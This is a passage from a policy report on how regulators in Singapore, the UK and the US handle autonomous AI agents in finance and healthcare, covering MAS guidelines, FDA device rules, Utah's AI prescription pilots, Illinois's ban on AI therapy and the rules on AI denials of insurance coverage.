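### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore has gone further than the UK in writing guidance specifically for AI. On 7 October 2026 its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and expressly include agents. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027.

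MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm that departs from them does not commit an offence or pay a penalty. But MAS inspects firms and can take their compliance into account when it assesses their risk, so its guidelines carry more weight than the FSB's practices.

MAS first proposed the guidelines in November 2025. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes the draft's four main parts: oversight, risk management systems, controls throughout an AI system's life, and the skills and capacity a firm needs. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. An agent that decides alone would score higher for reliance than one that prepares work for a clerk, so it would need stronger controls. As with the OCC's risk tiers, a clerk's nominal approval could lower the rating.

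Before the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) finalised its AI guidelines, Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong had described its approach as principles-based. Firms can adopt different methods in proportion to their risks, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026). A small insurer whose agent sorts incoming post should not need the same controls as a bank whose agent trades currencies.

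The more detailed work on agents is in documents that MAS produced with the industry. In March 2026 a group of financial institutions and other companies completed a risk management toolkit that covers agents and includes case studies, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*. In July MAS and several firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. It proposes a framework for agents that carry out financial tasks, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). Firms do not have to adopt the framework. "Runtime" means the time when software is running, rather than being built or tested. A simple runtime safeguard is a payment system that rejects an agent's order because it exceeds a limit.

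### What British firms report

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about AI since 2019. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms were already using AI in 2024. The 2026 survey also covered agents. It was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). The results reported in October cover 196 firms, 105 of which gave full responses.

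| Reported result | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Have agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Have agents with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Have agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Use or plan to use agents for trades, payments or customer outcomes | 9% at most |

Agents are therefore common in British finance, but few firms let them do what worries regulators most. The 2% with broad autonomy is two to four firms, depending on whether the percentage is of the full responses or of all 196. The percentages are also shares of firms, not of agents or transactions, so a bank with one experimental agent counts as much as a bank with 300, and the survey could miss a lot of autonomous work at a few firms.

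The survey may make agents look more common than they are, because the firms most interested in AI had more reason to complete a long voluntary questionnaire. But firms were also answering their own regulators, and one whose agent moves money with little supervision might have preferred not to mention it.

The survey cannot show that regulation keeps agents away from payments and trades, because firms would give the same answer about what their agents do whatever their reasons. A firm may keep an agent out of its payment system because a rule requires it, because its lawyers are unsure what the rules require, because the agent made mistakes in testing, or because the old software already works well.

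In the 2024 survey, the regulatory constraint on using AI that firms cited most often was data protection, followed by rules on resilience, cyber security and outside suppliers, and then the Consumer Duty. The main non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of the models. Firms were describing AI in general, before many of them had agents. In its June draft, the FSB likewise attributed banks' caution about using AI for core financial decisions to the higher risks and the difficulty of explaining the results.

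Better evidence would come from a bank that uses the same agent in two countries with different rules, or from firms that changed what an agent could do after a rule changed. The 2026 survey closed before the FSB's final guidance, Singapore's guidelines and the FCA's statement on agents, so it could at least serve as a baseline for the next survey.

The effects of rules and caution are hard to separate. A senior manager who could be fined for an agent's mistakes has a reason to make a clerk approve its payments, even though no rule requires this. The manager would call that caution, but might be less cautious without the Senior Managers Regime.

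## When does a health AI agent become a medical device, and what follows?

Financial regulators mostly supervise the firm that uses an agent, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks first at the product. If an agent is a medical device, its maker may need the FDA's authorisation before selling it, and must show that whatever the agent does alone is safe enough. If the agent is not a device, device law does not limit its autonomy, although other laws may.

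### The maker's purpose

US law defines a device by what its maker intends it to do. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the definition, which covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. An agent that only books appointments is therefore not a device, however capable its model, but a short script that calculates chemotherapy doses may well be one.

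The FDA judges what a product is intended for largely from its marketing and design. This leaves a gap for general-purpose assistants, whose makers can argue that they never intended users to ask about symptoms such as chest pain. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were then outside the FDA's purview. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer it interviewed, described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by keeping to administrative work.

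A device maker's obligations depend on the device's risk. Most moderate-risk devices that need review reach the market through a 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, which creates a category that can include later products. High-risk devices usually need clinical trials and full approval. Makers must also run a quality system and report adverse events.

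### Four criteria for an exemption

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software for clinicians out of the device definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains the four criteria that a software function must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
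2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

A function must meet all of these criteria to be exempt. The first alone excludes a lot of software, because the FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as information but continuous glucose monitor readings as a pattern. The third excludes software that makes recommendations to patients, even if the software never acts on those recommendations.

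The fourth criterion assumes that a clinician will make the decision. Suppose an agent reads a patient's record, chooses a drug and sends the order to the pharmacy. A doctor can read the log the next morning, but the treatment will already have begun, so the doctor has no recommendation to weigh. The agent also fails the third criterion, because it has replaced the doctor's judgement. The exemption thus requires something close to human-in-the-loop oversight, but a maker that wants its agent to act alone can still apply to have it authorised as a device.

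Having a clinician approve each recommendation does not guarantee the exemption either. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data it relies on, and what is missing from the patient's record. In one FDA example, a tool lists follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor has the time and training to consider them, but the tool is still a device because the doctor cannot tell which variables influenced the list.

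A language model's own explanation is too unreliable to solve this, but a maker could attach the relevant guideline passage to each suggestion for the doctor to check.

### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. It replaced a 2022 version. Critics of that version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that the statute did not, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA did not seek public comment before issuing the new guidance, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

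The most useful change for makers is that the FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The FDA calls this enforcement discretion. Its example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA reads the third criterion as covering lists of options but not a specific treatment directive. Taken literally, that reading would push makers to pad a list with inferior treatments when only one made sense.

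Enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption because the software remains a device in law and the FDA can change its policy. The guidance also leaves unclear who decides that only one option is appropriate. An agent that names one antibiotic when two would work equally well falls outside the policy, and a model handling thousands of different cases will probably do that sometimes.

The FDA remains strict about urgent decisions. The new policy can apply to software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis is also a device. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the software cannot meet the fourth criterion.

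The FDA also gives automation bias as a reason. Clinicians may follow incorrect advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt them, and the FDA holds that urgency makes both more likely. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for this, which is thin support, although later experiments have measured the bias more directly. In 2022 the FDA discussed automation bias under the third criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that it now belongs to the fourth, which lets makers answer the concern by showing that clinicians have the time and information to disagree.

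The guidance has no separate rule for generative AI. It never uses the word "generative" and mentions AI only in a list of techniques that a maker might have to describe. But Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the guidance reverses the FDA's 2022 position on two uses of interest in radiology. Under one of the FDA's examples, software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, provided the radiologist reviews, revises and finalises it. If the same software reads the scan itself, the FDA will regulate it as a device.

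### An eye test without an eye specialist

Device law can permit a machine to work without a clinician's interpretation. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, through the De Novo route. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes how a trained staff member at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes and the software gives a result on the spot, without a specialist or a remote reading service.

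The FDA relied on the *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. The researchers compared the software's results with a specialist reading centre's grading of wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of the central retina, all taken by certified photographers. The software had to detect disease that was "more than mild" in at least one eye, which 198 participants (23.8%) had.

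| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of people with the disease whom the software detected | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | Above 85% |
| Specificity: share of people without it whom the software cleared | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | Above 82.5% |
| Imageability: share of people whose images were good enough to analyse | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | |

In a clinic with the same rate of disease, 238 of every 1,000 people with usable images would have the disease. The software would find about 208 of them, miss 30 and send 71 healthy people to a specialist. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target, so the true sensitivity could be slightly lower than the trial's estimate. The FDA accepted these error rates for a test that can reach people who might otherwise have no eye examination.

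It also limited the device to adults with diabetes who do not already have a diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics should not use the device for patients who are pregnant, have persistent vision loss or have had certain eye treatments. If the image is usable, the software can only recommend seeing an eye specialist or coming back for another test in 12 months.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, explains that "autonomous" here means that no physician reviews the image at the point of care. The software identifies people who need a specialist but does not make the final diagnosis. The maker also accepts contractual liability for the software's judgements in place of the clinicians, which the review calls exceptional.

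Other companies have followed with autonomous retinopathy systems. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three validation studies of one such system in more than 1,200 patients.

A general-purpose agent lacks most of what made this possible. The retinopathy software answers one question about one kind of image, and experts can establish the right answer for each patient in a trial. An agent told to "manage this patient's diabetes" might have to interpret a rash, a missed prescription and a worried message from a daughter, and no reading centre can supply the right answer for every such combination. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA acknowledges that the possible inputs and outputs of generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

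The consequences of errors also differ. A false alarm from the eye test sends the patient to a specialist, who can correct it. A missed case is more serious, but retinopathy usually develops slowly and the next annual test may catch it. An agent that stops a heart drug by mistake may harm the patient before anyone looks at the record.

### Planned changes and models that keep changing

The FDA authorises a particular version of a device, and the maker generally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that when the maker of the retinopathy system paired a later version with a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study at eight primary care sites and took advice from the FDA on the design. A company that updates its software every month could not run such a study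 for every update.

A predetermined change control plan partly solves this problem. The maker describes future changes and how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new submission. The FDA began accepting such plans in 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

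UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, has one of these plans. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists changes the company may make, such as translating the app into Spanish, adding new insulin products or raising the maximum dose a clinician can configure. Each change must pass every test and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The FDA (2025) warned in its clearance letter that the company needs a new submission if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety.

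A language model fits this arrangement badly. A maker can specify a Spanish translation in advance, but not how the next version of another company's model will differ from the current one, and that company may also choose the update date. Tests that require an exact match are unsuitable for software that words its answers differently each time. Existing quality rules call for new checks when a design changes, but *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that a device's performance may drift even when nobody has deliberately modified it.

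Fixing the model version by contract and retesting after each update would help here too. But a fixed version eventually becomes obsolete, and the tests are useful only if they cover what patients actually say.

### Whether the FDA has authorised a language-model device

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

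UpDoc's publicity seems to contradict this. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the company announced in June 2026 what it called the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". The FDA had cleared an UpDoc app on 23 December 2025 in the category of drug-dose calculators. The FDA's decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but no language model.

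Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) suggests a plausible way to reconcile the two statements. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, was unsure whether the announcement concerned that clearance or a later one. On its reading, a language model talks to the patient and extracts facts such as glucose readings, and then conventional software calculates the dose under a plan set by the clinician. The two statements could both be true if the department counts only devices in which generative AI performs the medical function. So the FDA appears to have cleared a product that uses a language model, but there is no public record of it authorising one in which the model makes the treatment decision.

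The language model can still cause harm in this design. If a patient says "fifty" and it records "fifteen", the dosing software will correctly apply its rules to the wrong number. UpDoc has safeguards against some dangers. For example, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover. The FDA cleared UpDoc based on software and usability testing, without a clinical study of the device.

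UpDoc also shows that the FDA will accept some autonomy in treatment. The clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum dose, the glucose targets and the method of adjustment in advance. Within those limits, the app can give the patient a new dose without asking the clinician to approve it.

The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to a few generative tools, including two that draft radiology reports. This status gives their makers closer contact with reviewers, but it does not authorise the tools for sale.

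### The FDA's questions about agents

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to devices that use generative AI, with sessions on monitoring them after sale and managing changes to them. At its second meeting, a year later, experts raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it.

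According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting with no supervision, and by how much harm an incorrect output could do. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would be less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Advice to a patient about adjusting insulin would rank high even though the software only produces text, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking.

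The FDA models its testing on how medicine assesses doctors, who pass examinations and work under supervision without first facing every possible case. A generative device would take standard tests of knowledge and safety. Depending on its risk, it might then work on real cases with its answers hidden from the clinicians, or go through a clinical trial. Agents would also be tested on whether they detect when a tool has failed and whether they stop for a human before taking irreversible actions (an approval trigger).

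The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because trials can bankrupt small companies before they sell anything. Monitoring catches problems that no trial could predict, but only after the device has reached patients, so the trade suits a gout adviser better than a stroke agent. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

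Covington notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents, some of which may not be devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of comments had arrived by November. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety of these devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them.

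### A dose suggested, pre-filled or ordered

Suppose a patient with gout takes 100 mg a day of allopurinol, a drug that lowers uric acid. The latest blood test shows uric acid still too high, but the case is not urgent. A company sells clinics an agent that reads the patient's record and a published guideline and works out what the dose should be.

| Version | What the agent does | Probable classification |
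|---|---|---|
| Suggests options | Shows the doctor the case for staying at 100 mg or moving to 150 mg or 200 mg, with the test result and the guideline | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Suggests one dose | Recommends 200 mg | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if 200 mg is the only appropriate choice |
| Pre-fills the order | Enters 200 mg in the prescribing system for the doctor to sign or change | Unsettled, but at best the same as suggesting one dose |
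| Places the order | Sends 200 mg to the pharmacy | A device that needs authorisation |

The pre-filled order is the hardest to classify because the guidance has no example of one. The FDA exempts sets of standard orders from which a clinician can choose, but here the agent has already chosen. The company's best argument is that the doctor still has to review and finalise the order. But the FDA considers the level of automation when it applies the fourth criterion, and a doctor who sees only "200 mg" and a button marked "sign" has little to review. The company would have a stronger case if the screen also showed the test result, the guideline and the other doses.

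An agent that places the order itself is not exempt, even if a doctor can cancel the order later. The company would have to find an equivalent device or use another regulatory route, and show that the agent chooses doses safely and recognises patients it should not treat. State law would separately determine whether software may prescribe at all.

If the drug were insulin instead of allopurinol, even the first version could be a device. An agent that reads a continuous glucose monitor fails the first criterion, and one that advises on a dose the patient needs within minutes fails the fourth. The FDA already reviews Glucommander, which hospitals use to manage patients' glucose, as a device.

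The company could also follow UpDoc's example. The doctor would write a plan for each patient, such as raising the dose by 50 mg a month until the uric acid reaches the target. The plan would also set a ceiling of 300 mg and list symptoms that stop any increase. Fixed software would calculate each step, and a language model would only talk to the patient. This would still be a device, but the company would only have to test a short set of rules instead of everything a language model might decide.

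## May an AI agent prescribe, give therapy or refuse coverage without a clinician?

Even if the FDA authorised the gout agent to order allopurinol by itself, its maker would still face licensing and prescription laws. US states let only licensed people practise medicine, and federal law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. Utah has agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against a few AI companies, while Illinois has banned AI therapists. Insurers have more freedom because their software can usually approve a treatment, but a clinician generally has to make or review a refusal on medical grounds.

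### Why a licence is a separate limit

State licensing boards assess people, not products. Someone who diagnoses and prescribes without a licence generally breaks the law even if the advice is excellent, so evidence that an agent prescribes as well as a doctor does not make its prescriptions lawful.

The law allows some delegation. A doctor can sign a standing order under which nurses vaccinate patients the doctor never meets. Utah lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. But these nurses and pharmacists have their own licences.

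States also change the boundaries between professions. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, said his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

A 2024 Utah law lets the state temporarily waive rules for a company that tests an AI system under supervision. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, started renewing prescriptions under such a waiver in January 2026. The waiver's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title. The state will not treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice if Doctronic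 follows its safety plan. The waiver lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to a year, and the state can end it at any time.

Under the waiver, the state will also not discipline the licensed person named as the prescriber for relying on the software, provided they do not deal with the patient directly. Elish described operators who took the blame for systems they could not control, but here the prescriber is named on the renewal without risking their licence. Patients keep their right to sue.

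Utah cannot waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot therefore depends partly on federal regulators not intervening, which could change.

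### Renewing a prescription

A patient who wants a renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks a national database of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent medical events.
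4. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Allopurinol is on the list, but Doctronic could only renew the gout patient's prescription at 100 mg, because the software may not change a dose or start a new treatment. The pilot excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

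It also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026). But the memo proposes requiring recent laboratory results before the software renews certain blood thinners, so the original list was evidently less cautious than that description suggests. The memo also recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring a doctor's visit after about 90 days for patients on some blood thinners.

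### The acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah launched a pilot that lets Nolla Health's app issue initial acne prescriptions without a doctor. Patients photograph their face and give a medical history, and the app scores the severity of their acne (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

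Both pilots reduce the doctors' role in stages:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Assess acne and issue a first prescription |
| A doctor approves each case beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 prescriptions |
| A doctor reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th prescription |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

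Nolla's software has more clinical discretion because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug. But wrongly prescribing an acne cream will usually do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner. This may explain why Nolla needs fewer supervised cases, although a few hundred prescriptions are unlikely to reveal a rare, serious error.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October there were four such pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

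### What the first results show

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Where the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time. The software referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

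If these rates held for 1,000 requests, the software would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would query 65 of them, and for about 22 neither doctor would find the renewal appropriate on the information collected. In the first phase, those 22 patients would not get the drug until someone had asked more questions. In the last phase, doctors who sampled 10% of renewals would see about two of the 22, and only after the renewal. Most of the 22 renewals might be harmless, since a request for more information does not mean that the drug is dangerous.

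The figures have other weaknesses. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The reviewers were also checking recommendations the software had already made, so automation bias could have raised the agreement rate. A better test would have doctors decide the same cases without seeing the software's answer, and would track the patients' outcomes.

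After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, but the office thought they posed little danger to ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

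Seven months after launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reported that they would check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the signed agreement requires them to review every case for the next 1,000 patients. The state should clarify which is correct before the second phase begins.

### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it learned of the pilot only after its launch.

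The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that doctors were still approving every renewal, that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. The board is only advisory, so it could not stop the pilot itself. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

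The reply was convincing about the pilot's first phase but did not settle whether later phases would be safe. In a June letter focused on those later phases, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, argued that agreement between software and doctors does not by itself show that the software is safe to use alone. Before the state allows autonomous renewals, the College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence from varied groups of patients, including evidence on whether the software misses significant problems.

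The state's best argument is in the May memo, which compares the software with ordinary care instead of ideal care. Doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they cannot see. By one estimate the memo cites, about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them may stop taking their medicine. But the memo also concedes that a full medical record matters most for patients with long-term illness, who are the patients Doctronic serves. It recommends that the company encourage patients to share their records or see one of its clinicians by video, without requiring either.

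The comparison with rushed doctors is fair, but it is a better argument for a trial than for permanent permission. If ordinary renewals are careless, the state could also improve those.

### Who pays for a bad prescription

Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance covering its AI. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it remains unclear whether the company would bear the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, because courts have not yet had to decide.

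Insurance helps a patient only if the company is liable. State officials found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The memo proposed deleting the malpractice statement and exempting renewals from the cap. Utah addressed the problem in advance for Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by its AI's outputs.

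### States that forbid AI therapy

Illinois made the opposite choice for mental health. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A violation can cost up to $10,000. Even a licensed therapist may not let AI:

- make therapeutic decisions independently;
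- communicate with clients therapeutically;
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the therapist has not reviewed and approved;
- detect clients' emotions or mental states.

Illinois lets therapists use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and draft notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI helps with a session that is recorded or transcribed. An AI-written treatment plan can be lawful if a therapist approves it. AI-led therapeutic conversations are unlawful even with a therapist's approval, which makes the Illinois rule stricter on this point than one that only requires a human in the loop.

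Other states set different limits. Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, prohibits companies from offering AI programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Licensed providers there can use AI for administrative work. California's AB 489 bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, but does not ban the advice. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI, and restricts what their makers do with users' data. It also has an agreement for ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

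The argument for a ban is that someone in crisis may not recognise bad advice, and a chatbot may miss signs that a therapist would notice. But many people cannot get a therapist, and a ban may leave them with no help at all. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults by Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth, people who used a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could intervene, so the trial supports human-on-the-loop therapy more than unsupervised therapy, though Illinois forbids both.

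The Illinois ban exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, so it may not cover a general-purpose assistant that is never advertised as a therapist. Banning apps built for therapy could therefore push some users towards assistants that were not designed to provide it.

### Refusing to pay for treatment

Insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving an expensive treatment. The insurer then decides whether the treatment is medically necessary. Software can make this decision in seconds, but most of the rules restrict using it to refuse approval.

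Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. Because the ban covers delay, an agent that approved the easy requests and left the rest in a queue for three weeks could break the law without refusing any.

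SB 1120 is less clear about approvals, though it probably allows AI to make them automatically. It requires a licensed professional to make any "determination of medical necessity", which, read literally, includes a favourable one. But its ban on AI decisions covers only denials, delays and changes, as did the older California rule on who may turn down a request.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Before such a plan refuses any part of a request on medical grounds, a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review the decision. In 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told these plans they could use an algorithm to predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end the care on the prediction alone.

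WISeR, a federal pilot that began in January 2026, brings similar reviews to traditional Medicare in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to examine requests for certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste, such as some knee operations and skin substitutes. A licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. The clinician's independence is especially important because the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to find grounds for refusal.

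| Type of cover | Who must decide or review a refusal on medical grounds? | Can software approve alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans under California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Probably |
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise | Yes |
| Traditional Medicare under WISeR | A licensed clinician | Yes |
| Employers' self-funded plans | Federal rules require no clinician at first, but the plan must consult one on appeal | Yes |

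The last row is a large exception because most American workers with employer insurance are in self-funded plans, to which state insurance laws such as SB 1120 generally do not apply. The clinician rules also cover only medical judgement, so software can usually reject a request for a non-medical reason, such as an expired policy.

### Why approvals are easier to automate

The FSB suggested having a person approve health insurance claims, whereas American law mostly requires a person for refusals. The American approach makes sense because a refusal overrules the clinician who recommended the treatment, and a mistaken one can leave a patient without care. An approval follows the clinician's recommendation, and a mistaken one usually costs the insurer money. The insurer also saves money by refusing, so it has less reason to look for wrongful refusals than for wrongful approvals.

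Appeals by patients do not reliably correct these mistakes. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients and providers appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023, and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. This success rate suggests that many patients who did not appeal could have won. It does not show that four in five refusals were wrong, because people probably appeal their strongest cases.

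Requiring a clinician's signature does not guarantee a careful decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A signature given after 1.2 seconds protects a patient no better than the clerk's 400 daily confirmations protected the loan applicant in Lyon. SB 1120 is stronger than a rule that only requires a signature because it specifies what the clinician must consider.

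This reasoning applies less well to prescriptions. Doctronic's software also approves prescriptions on its own and refers doubtful cases to a doctor, but a wrongly approved drug can injure the patient as well as cost money. Automatic approval is safest where a clinician has already examined the patient and any loss from a mistake falls on someone else.

### Federal bills and state laws

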